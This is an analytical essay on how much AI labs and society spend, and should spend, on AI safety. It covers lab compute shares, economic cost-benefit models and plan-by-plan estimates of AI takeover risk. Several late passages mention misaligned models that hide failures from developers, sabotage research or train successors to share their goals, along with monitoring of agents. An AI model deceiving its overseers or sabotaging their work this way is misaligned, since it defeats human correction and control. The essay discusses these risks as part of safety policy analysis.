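Headcount alone does not measure results. The columnist notes that one person was the main author of Anthropic's constitution, the 84-page document that sets out how its Claude models should behave, and that a core team of about a dozen, out of about 4,000 employees, did most of DeepMind's work on protein folding. The columnist offers both as signs of how few people work on celebrated projects. But the protein work won a Nobel Prize, so it is at least as good an example of how much a tiny share of a company's staff can achieve.

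Publication counts are weaker evidence. For *how much of ai labs research is safety*, the researchers had a language model classify the labs' research outputs by title as safety, capabilities or something else. The sample, according to *safety blogs*, was 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from DeepMind. OpenAI's posts span ten years, or about six a year, so reclassifying one post changes that year's share by about 17 percentage points. The researchers warn against comparing DeepMind's paper index with the other companies' blogs, and think DeepMind's share is closer to the true division of researchers' time. Labs also have commercial reasons not to publish capabilities results, which would make safety's share of publications larger than its share of their research.

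These are the main figures side by side:

| Figure | Numerator | Denominator | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (pledge) | Compute for superintelligence alignment, over four years | Compute OpenAI had secured to date | 2023 | Gan |
| At least a third (call) | Safety and ethical use | AI research and development budgets | 2024 | Gan |
| 373 people, about 3.4% (outside estimate) | Staff identified as working on safety | More than 11,000 employees at four labs | Early 2026 | Mint |
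| About 6% (lab's estimate) | Compute for safety work | Anthropic's AI research and development compute | July 13–20, 2026 | Anthropic |
| About 12% (lab's estimate) | Compute for safety work | The AI-driven part of that research | July 13–20, 2026 | Anthropic |
| About 20% (lab's estimate) | Extra compute for monitoring | The inference OpenAI monitors | August 2026 | Xataka |
| Dozens, then more than 100 people (reassignment) | Staff moved to safety and security | None given | November 2026 | Mathur |

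### Where safety work begins and ends

Better record-keeping would fix some of this, but safety and capability research would still overlap. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions was alignment research, and it also made the model far more useful to customers. In November, Anthropic announced measures that include improving its reinforcement learning environments and pre-training data to make its models better aligned. Work on the same environments and data can also make a model more capable.

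How a lab counts work that improves both alignment and capability can matter more than how much of that work it does. Suppose a lab has 100 units of research compute and uses 6 for work that is purely about safety and another 10 for a training run that improves both. Its safety share is 6 percent if it counts none of the run, 11 percent if it counts half, and 16 percent if it counts all of it.

Security spending is similarly hard to classify. Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters that make it harder for hackers to steal model weights, the numbers that determine how a model operates. A thief who ran a stolen model without safeguards could do great harm, so the clusters count as safety spending. The company also plans to move more of its research into secure environments to protect its algorithmic secrets, but any company with valuable secrets would want to do that even if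 AI carried no catastrophic risk.

In August, about 30,000 AI agents at a time were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and all their actions passed through an online monitor before execution. The monitor's compute could be counted as safety spending or as part of the cost of running agents. With an overhead like OpenAI's, this choice would noticeably change the safety share.

Each company currently makes these choices for itself. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements, according to Business Today. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every workload's chip-hours and details such as its type, user, model and data. In an example disclosure from the paper, capability research takes 66 percent of a lab's compute without pacing and 20 percent with it.

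They mainly distinguish capability research from everything else. Errors matter less for that distinction than they would for separating safety work from the rest. They think robust auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points of a lab's compute, a regulator could tolerate it when checking whether capability research had fallen from 66 percent to 20 percent. But if safety's share were 6 percent, the error would be as large as the share itself.

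Staff who divide their time between safety and other work are even harder to count. An engineer who spends Monday on a training run and Tuesday testing the resulting model for deception does both capabilities and safety work, and Anthropic's claim that safety is embedded across its teams implies that it has many such people. The claim may be true, but nobody can check it by counting the staff of a safety department.

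### The same spending under different denominators

According to Josh You's figures, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. To convert the 6 percent into dollars, we also need to know how much of that spending went to research. At one frontier lab, according to the 2026 accounts that Gan cites, serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of the compute bill. As an illustration, if Anthropic spent the full $10 billion, 73 percent of it went to research, and the July week was typical, then safety compute cost about $440 million that quarter.

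| Denominator | The same $440 million as a percentage |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's research compute in the quarter | 6% |
| Its capability research compute (the safety tax) | 6.4% |
| All its compute in the quarter | 4.4% |
| All its compute in the whole of 2023 ($433 million) | 101% |
| A quarter's output of a $30 trillion economy | 0.006% |

On these assumptions, Anthropic now spends more on safety compute in three months than it spent on all compute in 2023, although more than 95 percent of its compute still goes to other things. If it had made a pledge like OpenAI's, defined as a fifth of the compute it had in 2023, it would appear to have exceeded that pledge many times over.

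The row for all compute in the quarter is the relevant one for models that turn a safety share into a probability. Anthropic's share in that row is 4.4 percent, slightly less than the 5 percent of compute that Gan's reference lab devotes to safety research. If research took only 55 percent of Anthropic's compute, as it does in Gan's lab, the share would be 3.3 percent. Gan's assumed starting point is therefore of the right order, though perhaps a little high, for the one lab that has published a number.

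## Economic estimates of how much society should spend

One lab's safety compute costs an estimated $440 million a quarter. To judge whether that is too little, economists treat AI like other threats to life. They work out how much people would pay to reduce the risk, then compare that with the cost of reducing it.

### Covid and the price of a 1 percent risk

Jones first compares AI risk with the Covid-19 pandemic. The disease had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent, and the United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people cut back on economic activity. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least as high as that mortality rate, so giving up a similar share of GDP to reduce it might be worthwhile. Jones doesn't rely heavily on the comparison, because the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount. In 2020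 he and two colleagues had estimated that people would give up 28 percent of GDP to avoid a mortality rate of 0.44 percent.

His main argument uses the official $10 million value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average person, more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000). But the $100,000 is a single payment that protects perhaps 40 years of remaining life. Spread over two decades, it comes to $5,000 a year, or between 5 and 6 percent of GDP.

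That is the most people should pay to remove the risk completely. How much they should spend depends on how far spending can reduce the risk.

### From a price to a budget

In Jones's model, a person divides income between consumption and safety for a period of about ten years. At the end of the period, AI either kills everyone or never does. The best budget is the one at which the last dollar spent on safety is worth as much as the last dollar of consumption. That requirement produces the condition given earlier:

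s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V.

The effectiveness of spending, η, is the least certain factor. Jones guesses that it is at least 0.01, so spending 1 percent more would lower a 1 percent risk to 0.9999 percent or less. He sets the remaining risk, δ, at 1 percent over the next two decades and the value of life relative to a year's consumption, V, at 180. Multiplying the three gives 0.018, so the best share is about 1.8 percent.

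For more detailed results, Jones needs to know how risk falls as spending rises. His assumption amounts to

risk = δ₀ × [1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)^X],

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the fraction of it that money can remove, and X is total spending, measured in years of GDP. The first year's worth of GDP removes a fraction ξ of the removable risk, the second removes the same fraction of what is left, and so on. In his baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent and both φ and ξ are 0.5. One year of GDP then lowers the risk to 0.75 percent, two years lower it to 0.625 percent, and no amount of money can get it below 0.5 percent. Under the power-law hazard discussed earlier, effectiveness was constant. Here it is tiny for small budgets and increases as they grow, at least at first.

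Jones changes one assumption at a time and reports these results:

| Scenario | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains | Effectiveness (η) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% | 0.28 |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% | 0.21 |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% | 0.27 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% | 0.06 |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% | 0.70 |
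| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% | 0.07 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% | 0.21 |
| The catastrophe is 20 years away | 10.2% | 0.62% | 0.28 |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% | 0.23 |

Even the best budget leaves much of the risk. In the baseline, society spends almost a sixth of its income on safety for a decade and still faces two-thirds of the original risk.

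Only the last row puts value on people who are not yet alive. Shulman and Thornley also argue that the case for spending to prevent catastrophes doesn't depend on future generations. They worry that the usual argument from the long-term future would justify cutting the risk even if it required extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They say a democratic government can't base its policy on that argument, but it can use ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

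Because all these inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random values. The starting risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the removable fraction from 0 to 100 percent, and the fraction of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove from 0 to 99 percent. The value of life and the length of the period varied too. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. When the starting risk could be as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent.

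In a third of the main runs, however, the best budget was zero. This happens when even the first dollar of safety spending is worth less than a dollar of consumption, because the risk is very small, money does little to reduce it, or both. With the other baseline values unchanged, the best budget is zero if the starting risk is 0.1 percent. It is also zero if the starting risk stays at its baseline level but only 10 percent of it is removable.

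In a Stanford business school article about the research (Gilson, 2026), Jones said that he couldn't give the exact number but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now."

### A problem with the units

The percentages look too high for the assumptions behind them. As Jones notes in his slides, spending a year's GDP lowers the baseline risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only $25,000 per person, while a year's GDP is $85,000 per person. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years would cost each person about $134,000, for a reduction in risk worth about $33,000.

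The discrepancy seems to arise because Jones measures income in units of ten years of GDP when he works out how far spending reduces the risk, but in units of one year of consumption when he values a life. This makes life look ten times as valuable as it should, relative to the sacrifice.

Correcting this doesn't require a new model, because the best share of GDP to spend depends on the starting risk and the value of life only through their product. Dividing the value of life by ten therefore has the same effect as dividing the starting risk by ten. With consistent units, the best share for a 1 percent starting risk is zero. The 8.3 percent of GDP that Jones reports for a starting risk of 0.5 percent applies to a risk of 5 percent, and the baseline's 15.8 percent applies to a risk of 10 percent. The best share would probably be zero in most runs of his main simulation, since none has a starting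 risk above 2 percent.

Jones's conclusion still holds for anyone who accepts the median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. But it no longer holds for people who think the risk is 1 percent, whom he also wanted to persuade.

The same correction applies to the simpler calculation. The 1.8 percent is a share of one year's income, about $1,000 per person or $340 billion nationally. Spread over ten years, that is $34 billion a year. Jones ends his slides by calling $100 billion, a third of a percent of GDP, "straightforward to justify." That is true of a one-off payment, if one accepts his guess about effectiveness, but the risk would have to be about 3 percent to justify spending that much every year for a decade.

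### What a small budget implies about beliefs

Suppose society spends 0.01 percent of one year's GDP on AI safety, which is $3 billion in a $30 trillion economy. (At the rate estimated earlier, Anthropic's safety compute alone would account for more than half of that.) With V at 180, this budget is optimal only if

η × δ = 0.0001 / 180 ≈ 5.6 in ten million.

If effectiveness is 0.01, the risk must be about 0.006 percent. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) estimates that the world spent just over $100 million on AI safety in 2024. If the United States had paid for all of it, the same calculation would give a risk of about 0.0002 percent.

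These figures describe how much risk a rational spender would believe there is, rather than how much risk remains after the spending. Cutting the budget from $3 billion to $100 million would reduce the implied risk to one-thirtieth, but the actual risk would not fall.

The implied belief about risk also depends on the guess about effectiveness. For a budget of $3 billion, or 0.01 percent of a year's GDP, Jones's baseline curve gives an effectiveness of about 0.000035 instead of 0.01. This raises the implied risk to 1.6 percent, nearly 300 times as high. On that curve, such a small budget is almost never the best choice. People who think the risk is well below 1.6 percent should spend nothing, while those who think it is 5 percent should spend several percent of GDP.

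Asteroids offer a better test of this kind of inference, because scientists can estimate both the danger and what has been done about it. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), a published comment on Jones, uses them to calculate how much Americans have been willing to pay to avoid a disaster on this scale. Chevalier puts the risk of an asteroid strike that kills all or a substantial part of the US population at 2.4 in a million per year, and guesses that US planetary defense has halved it. Over ten years, that lowers the probability by 12 in a million, which is equivalent to saving about 4,000 lives in a population of 340 million. The program cost about $3 billion on a generous estimate, so the country paid around $750,000 per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's approach would suggest.

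The government knew the published figure for asteroid risk, but spent only as much as would be justified if the risk were a tenth of that and a life were valued at $7.5 million. If it treats AI the same way, a given safety budget is consistent with believing in a risk ten times as high as Jones's formula implies.

Chevalier suggests several reasons for the low spending. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or they may find small probabilities hard to judge. Indifference is an unlikely explanation, since 60 percent of American adults in a 2023 survey she cites wanted asteroid defense to be a top priority for NASA.

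Free-riding could also explain low spending. Deflecting an asteroid protects every country, including those that paid nothing. Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroid defense as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing. Chevalier expects the problem to be worse for AI, because developing it brings immediate profits. If one country restrains its own developers, others might even take more risks. A country might therefore spend little on AI safety because it hopes others will pay, or because it believes that paying alone won't help. Doubts about whether safety research works would also keep spending low, even among people who think the danger is great.

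### How much risk would be worth taking?

Jones takes the arrival of advanced AI as given. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) asks whether a benevolent planner would want it to arrive, given some probability (informally called "p(doom)") that it causes human extinction. The planner can choose a world in which humans remain in charge and consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year, or one in which AI takes over. If AI takes over, it either kills everyone immediately, with probability p, or makes consumption grow by 30 percent a year forever.

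If W₀ is the total welfare in the first world and W_A is the welfare in the second when all goes well, the planner is indifferent when W₀ = (1 − p) × W_A. The highest tolerable risk is therefore

p = 1 − W₀ / W_A.

With a discount rate of 3 percent a year and a risk aversion of 1.5, this comes to 0.28 percent. (One passage in the paper gives 0.0028 percent, apparently by mistakenly adding a percent sign to the probability 0.0028.) The planner would also accept certain extinction, as long as it came at least 196 years after the takeover. The two results are closely related because, at this discount rate, everything that happens after year 196 counts for about 0.28 percent of the total.

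The tolerable risk depends heavily on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The planner accepts a 45 percent chance of extinction if risk aversion is 1, but only about 0.001 percent if it is 2. Above 1, there is a limit to how good life can get, however rich people become, so faster growth adds little for people who are already well off. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1 because most empirical estimates are that high. But they point out that the decision may fall to a few political leaders and AI executives who are much less cautious.

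Jones found a similar pattern in an earlier paper. If AI raised growth to 10 percent a year, people with a risk aversion of 1 would accept a one-time extinction risk of 33 percent, and people with a risk aversion of 2 or 3 would accept at most 2 percent. But if AI also halved death rates by curing diseases, even people with a risk aversion of 3 would accept about 25 percent, because they consider dying of cancer as bad as dying because of AI. Growiec and Prettner's figure of 0.28 percent doesn't include this medical benefit.

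The tolerable risk also depends on the level of consumption at which life stops being worth living. They set this level, which they call a subsistence threshold, at 1. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 in the same units. These units appear to be dollars per year, which would put the threshold at one dollar a year. With a threshold this low, the planner values a year of life at about 430 times a year's consumption. Jones's ratio of 180, for a person with 40 years left to live, is only 4.5 per year of life. Raising the threshold to about $4,400 a year would match that figure and, with the other assumptions unchanged, raise the tolerable risk from 0.28 percent to about 20 percent.

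Growiec and Prettner then ask how much the planner would pay to make AI safe if nobody can stop it from arriving. For this they use a risk aversion of 1, since at higher values the planner would give up almost everything. To remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction, the planner would sacrifice 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever. Their equations reduce to

share given up = 1 − e^(−p × (ln C₀ + g/ρ)),

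where C₀ is today's consumption, g is the growth rate under AI and ρ is the discount rate. The exponent is 0.1 × (10.8 + 10), or about 2.1. This result is much less sensitive to the subsistence threshold, and matching Jones's value of life only lowers it to about 77 percent.

Giving up 87.5 percent of consumption is more bearable when consumption grows by 30 percent a year. People who keep an eighth of it are back at today's standard of living after seven years, whereas without that growth they would stay poor.

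The 87.5 percent is also what a planner would pay to eliminate the risk with certainty, which no one can currently offer. Growiec and Prettner's model has no equivalent of Jones's effectiveness term, so their figure is the most a planner would pay, not a recommended budget. They conclude that society spends far too little on safety research, but this follows only if more research would reduce the risk.

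### Objections to the estimates

In a 2025 discussion of Jones's paper, the economist Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York questioned Jones's guess about effectiveness. Jones's simulations don't use that guess, and they allow for spending that achieves almost nothing. But the range of effectiveness in the simulations is also a judgment. It assumes that spending a year's GDP is as likely to remove more than half of the removable risk as less than half. A year of US GDP is about $30 trillion, thousands of times what anyone has spent on AI safety, and there is no evidence on the effectiveness of research at anywhere near that scale.

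Another objection is that economists estimate the value of life from what people will pay to avoid small risks, which can't simply be scaled up to large ones. If people will pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of death, the implied value of a life is $10 million, but few people could pay $5 million to avoid a 50 percent chance. Jones's model accounts for this because each further dollar spent reduces welfare more as consumption falls. When he uses a shortcut that ignores this effect and most of the diminishing returns to spending, the baseline answer rises from 15.8 to 40 percent of GDP. The units still need correcting.

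It is harder to say whether human extinction is as bad as the sum of the individual deaths, an assumption that Chevalier and Lashkari both question. Chevalier's asteroid figures suggest that governments act as though extinction were less bad than this sum. Anyone who cares about future generations would say it is worse, and Jones's last scenario shows how much difference that makes.

The models also treat safety as something society buys separately from AI. Lashkari points out that most of the measures Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024 would also affect how AI develops. Gans goes further in *i think we will be ok*, saying that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI progress dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. Gans overlooks the research and monitoring that labs already pay for. But if slowing down provides most of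 the protection, most of the cost will be lost growth. Safety budgets don't include that cost, just as they don't include the cost of Anthropic's six-week training delay.

Even a worthwhile safety budget might not be the best use of the money. One commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's post noted that charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save a life in poor countries for about $5,000, a two-thousandth of the $10 million at which Jones values a life. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was addressing policymakers, who routinely use that figure to decide how much to spend on protecting Americans. The reply is reasonable, but it means Jones's result is about what the US government should do under its own rules, not where a dollar does the most good.

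Finally, the result depends on the starting risk. Lashkari lists several biases that could distort surveys of AI researchers, including overconfidence and question framing. He also asks whether a planner who can't settle on one probability should prepare for the highest one in a plausible range. That choice could affect the result more than anything else in the model. For a range of 1 to 10 percent, with Jones's other baseline values and consistent units, the planner should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year when using the highest probability and nothing when using the lowest.

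## Greenblatt's risk estimates for five levels of political will

The economists need a starting risk and a curve for how quickly spending lowers it. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, instead judges how likely an AI takeover is in each of five futures. These futures, described in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025), differ in how much governments and AI companies are willing to do for safety. He measures most of the commitments in lead time, the time developers can spend on safety before a rival catches up.

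| Plan | Who acts | What safety work gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years and extensive investment |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team in a company that gives it minimal support | Limited compute |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover at 7 percent under Plan A, which has full international cooperation, and 75 percent under Plan E, which has almost no effort. These risks correspond to cumulative hazards of 0.073 and 1.386, so his estimates imply that moving from Plan E to Plan A would remove about 95 percent of the hazard. Finding which step between the two removes the most hazard requires risk estimates for the intermediate plans, and calculating an average risk also requires a probability for each plan. A 2026 comparison of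 similar plans, in a project Greenblatt co-wrote, makes both calculations possible.

### What Plan A would involve

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario year by year from 2027 to 2040 and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the US and Chinese governments agree to slow down.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes the deal. In 2029 the owners of large data centers and chip factories declare their major purchases and sales, and each country sends inspectors to the other. By the end of the year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of AI compute. All new training runs stop in the meantime, though existing models can stay in use. Research restarts in 2030 under rules that make almost all of it public. By 2035 AI matches top human experts in every field, and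 developers stop increasing its capabilities until regulators begin to loosen the limits in 2040.

Each side also builds its new data centers where the other could easily destroy them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. A country that broke the deal would lose that compute.

Very little of this costs much money. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, executive director of the AI Futures Project, report that the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. The main sacrifice is a decade's delay in building superintelligence, which is a good reason to measure commitment in time rather than money.

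### How much risk each step removes

Eli Lifland, another of the six authors, compared the plans in a supplement to the scenario. Some of the letters have changed meaning since 2025. Plan B now means sabotaging China's AI projects to gain time. Under Plan C the leading lab gives up part of its lead, and a new Plan C+ adds domestic regulation. Plan D means racing at almost full speed while spending at least 1 percent of resources on safety, and spending less than that counts as Plan E.

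The takeover risks below are Lifland's median guesses, assuming somebody attempts the plan from early 2029. The odds are the range of estimates from five of the authors. The hazards are derived from the takeover risks.

| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI capable of takeover | Takeover risk | Cumulative hazard | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | About 6 years | 28% | 0.33 | 3–15% |
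| B | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 0.69 | 8–15% |
| C+ | About 1.5 years | 55% | 0.80 | 8–25% |
| C | About 1.1 years | 60% | 0.92 | 10–20% |
| D | About 1 year | 75% | 1.39 | 25–50% |

Plan B gains time through conflict, so it isn't really a step towards coordination. If we leave it out, the steps from D to C, C to C+ and C+ to A reduce the hazard by 0.47, 0.12 and 0.47. The first and last reductions are equal because both steps multiply the chance of avoiding takeover by 1.6. But the last step lowers the probability of takeover by 27 percentage points and the first by only 15, because the last starts from a higher chance of avoiding it.

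Going from D to C takes a little over a month extra, while going from C+ to A takes an extra four and a half years. If Lifland's guesses are right, the first month is by far the most valuable, presumably because a lab willing to slow down at all would also take safety more seriously in other ways.

Weighting each plan's risk by the midpoint of its odds gives an average takeover risk of 61 percent. This leaves out futures that aren't in the table, such as an indefinite halt. Using the most hopeful or most pessimistic odds within the authors' ranges only moves the average to about 56 or 67 percent. The average is high because even the middle plans carry a risk of at least 50 percent.

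The scenario also gives a rough estimate of the risk if labs spend a fifth of their compute on safety. In the Plan C story, the leading labs tell the president that they can spend 20 percent of their compute on safety research and still move comfortably faster than China. Lifland puts the risk under that plan at 60 percent. The labs start this spending after a short pause, and then go back to using AI to build better AI.

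Futures without an AI takeover can also be bad. Lifland gives Plan A a 42 percent chance of leading to a great future, which leaves 30 percent for futures that are neither great nor a takeover by misaligned AI. In an August interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo ranked concentration of power and a third world war right behind loss of control. A plan that reduced takeover risk could still make the future worse if it helped one government or company dominate the rest.

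### Why the plan with the lowest risk isn't the main target

Greenblatt concluded in 2025 that people should put most of their effort into Plans C and D, and he emphasized the role of AI companies' staff and leaders. Plan A is much safer, but preparing for a plan helps only if that plan happens.

Suppose researchers find a method that would cut the hazard by a tenth under one plan. Under Plan D, it would lower Lifland's risk from 75 to 71.3 percent. He gives that plan a 25 percent chance, so the overall risk would fall by 0.9 percentage points. Under Plan A, the same proportional cut would lower the risk from 28 to 25.6 percent. Even if Plan A had a 15 percent chance, the highest the authors give it, the overall risk would fall by less than 0.4 points.

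An extra researcher would also make a larger difference under Plan D. The supplement's estimates are 200 researcher-years of total safety work under Plan D and a million under Plan A. One more researcher-year would add 0.5 percent to the total under Plan D and 0.0001 percent under Plan A.

The calculation changes for people who can influence which plan happens. On Lifland's figures, moving one percentage point of probability from D to A lowers the overall risk by 0.47 points, and moving it from D to C lowers it by 0.15. A campaign for international cooperation could therefore be a third as likely to succeed as a campaign inside the labs and still be about as valuable.

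In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Greenblatt said that Plan A isn't likely to happen but that pushing for something like it seems worthwhile. He thinks a partial or badly executed version would still be useful, because verification and very strong transparency would help a lot even without the rest of the plan. If he is right, a failed attempt at Plan A may still lead to a better outcome than Plan D.

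### How much depends on who is guessing

Greenblatt's figures are one person's judgment, and his own co-authors disagree with many of them. For Plan C, he puts the risk of takeover at about 20 percent, Brendan Halstead at about a third, Lifland and Romeo Dean at about half, and Thomas Larsen and Kokotajlo at roughly 70 percent. As hazards, these run from 0.22 to 1.20, more than a fivefold difference between people who worked on the same scenario. (Lifland's own figure is 60 percent in the supplement, so the authors may not have been imagining quite the same version of Plan C.)

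Under Plan D, the risk estimates range from 45 percent for Greenblatt to 90 percent for Kokotajlo. They roughly agree on how much moving from Plan D to Plan C would lower the risk, by 25 percentage points for Greenblatt and 20 for Kokotajlo. But the hazard falls by only 0.37 for Greenblatt, compared with 1.10 for Kokotajlo. When the initial risk is higher, safety work has to remove more hazard to lower the probability by a similar amount.

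The authors are much closer together on Plan A, with risk estimates from 19 to 30 percent. If that range includes Greenblatt, his estimate for Plan A is now at least 19 percent, far above the 7 percent he gave in 2025. The 2025 and 2026 plans aren't identical, so he may not have changed his mind. Still, he put the risk under Plan C at 20 percent, so on these numbers moving from Plan C to Plan A would lower his estimate by at most one point, compared with at least 40 points for Kokotajlo.

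Kokotajlo has also cited a roughly 15 percent risk of total catastrophe under Plan A, according to Rodriguez and Cox. That is lower than any of the authors' estimates of takeover risk under the plan, although it may describe a narrower event. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in his precise estimates but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D. The ranking is better supported than the numbers, but it comes from a small group who share many assumptions. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Mowshowitz quotes, rejects one of the most important of these assumptions, that superintelligence would be close to all-powerful.

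### Political will may depend on the danger

Moving the world from one plan to another might not reduce risk by the difference between the two plans' risks. Governments might cooperate only after frightening accidents, and those accidents would be more common if alignment were hard. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement noticed that the scenario seems to assume political leaders will have accepted the idea of a race to superintelligence by 2028, perhaps because events forced them to.

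Suppose, with made-up numbers, that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, the risk is 90 percent under Plan D and 50 percent under Plan A. If it is easy, the risk is 40 percent under Plan D and 10 percent under Plan A. Accidents lead to Plan A in 30 percent of the hard worlds and 10 percent of the easy ones, and the rest follow Plan D. The average risk is then 40 percent in the worlds that reach Plan A and 62 percent in the others, a gap of 22 points. This gap understates the benefit of moving a world from Plan D to Plan A, which would lower its risk by 34 points on average, because alignment is more often hard in the worlds that reach Plan A by themselves.

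The gap could instead exaggerate what the agreement itself achieves. A world that agrees on Plan A probably has unusually capable governments, which would have handled AI better under any plan. Lifland's figures are conditional on somebody attempting the plan, but it's unclear whether he pictured today's governments attempting it or the kind of governments that would choose to.

### Time and spending

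Lead time reduces risk only if developers use it for safety work, and money can't always make up for a lack of time. Kokotajlo points out that a misaligned model might hide its failures until it is too late to correct them, and that developers may have to stop and redo training several times. He thinks a few months are probably too short, and even a decade probably wouldn't be enough if humans did all the research. He finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed could solve the problem in a few years.

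Lifland's comparison shows how much depends on whether time or spending gets the credit. Safety compute rises from 500,000 H100-years under Plan D to 100 billion under Plan A, a factor of 200,000. (An H100-year is the work one of Nvidia's H100 chips does in a year.) The hazard falls by a factor of only 4.2. If compute explained the whole reduction, the exponent β in the power-law hazard used earlier for the risk contours would be

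β = ln 4.2 / ln 200,000 ≈ 0.12,

and halving the hazard would take about 350 times as much compute. If time explained it instead, the increase from one year to six would give a β of 0.8, and halving the hazard would take about 2.4 times as long. Neither figure is a measurement of anything, since the plans also differ in staff, transparency and regulation. But someone who read the comparison as a price list for compute would conclude that safety spending is nearly useless, which isn't what Lifland believes.

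Much of the extra compute comes from waiting while the world's supply grows. Hamamoto's figures imply that the world in the scenario has about 280 million H100-equivalents when the deal begins and 60 billion five years later, by 2034. A fixed share of that supply would then provide more than 200 times as much safety work as at the start.

Waiting adds risk if the agreement doesn't last. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites the scenario authors' estimate of a roughly 48 percent chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. At a constant rate, that is about 32 percent over the six years Lifland expects Plan A to take. Lifland's 28 percent estimate of takeover risk assumes only that the plan is attempted, so it presumably includes some of these failures. Friedman's main objection is that a scenario meant to test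 a policy can't just assume the political change the policy needs. That is a strong objection to treating the scenario as a forecast, though the authors concede much of it by giving Plan A low odds.

### Revisions since 2025

Greenblatt has become more worried that the danger could arrive soon, and he raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15 percent to just under 30 percent, according to Redwood Research (2026). He also told Transformer, in *No, alignment isn’t solved*, that basic methods for using AI to help people supervise stronger AI have worked better than he expected, but that people have put less effort into developing them than he had hoped. In terms of the risk models, safety work may be more productive than he thought, but the world is doing less of it than he had hoped.

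Earlier automation would leave less time to build political will. In his figures, Lifland assumes the chosen plan begins in early 2029, but Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated AI research is the end of 2028. In the Lawfare interview, Kokotajlo said he possibly regretted a scenario in which nothing important happens until the deal with China. He now thinks domestic regulation would be easier to achieve and would make a deal more likely. The AI Futures Project has since proposed compute floors and a risk ceiling for American labs.

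## The AI Futures Project's proposal for compute floors and a risk ceiling

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposes rules that the US government could impose on American labs without waiting for a deal with China. A week earlier, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter asking the government to prepare for pacing. The AI Futures Project wrote the proposal in response, in about a week, and calls it tentative. Gan has since built models using the proposal's example figures.

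### The four options

The simplest option, which the AI Futures Project sees as a stopgap, is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including models that companies use only internally. The government could let companies use compute only to serve customers, and any chips that customers didn't need would sit idle. Companies could still stockpile training data and make existing models cheaper to run.

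Compute floors would let some capability research continue. In the group's example, at least 70 percent of a company's compute goes to outside customers and at least 25 percent to published safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. The customer floor keeps revenue coming in, but a lab could exploit it by serving an outside firm that uses the lab's models to generate training data and sends the data back. Companies would therefore have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data.

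Another option is to let companies use a model for AI research only after some time, perhaps nine months, has passed since it finished training. A misaligned model might sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals, and the wait would delay when any model working in the lab is capable of that. The public would also probably get each model before the lab's own researchers could use it.

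The last option is a risk ceiling. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk each company will create over a coming period. The government would average their estimates, giving each assessor the same weight for every company, and require the result to stay below a threshold such as 1 percent existential risk per month. The group thinks this would be the best option if done well, but it would take longer to prepare and be hard to carry out competently.

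The AI Futures Project recommends starting with the simplest rule and moving to more complex ones, but choosing only one rule from among the compute floors and the age limit. All its members want strict pacing by roughly the time AI fully automates software engineering. Their median forecasts for that date range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about how much strict pacing would help today, but all want a milder version piloted now.

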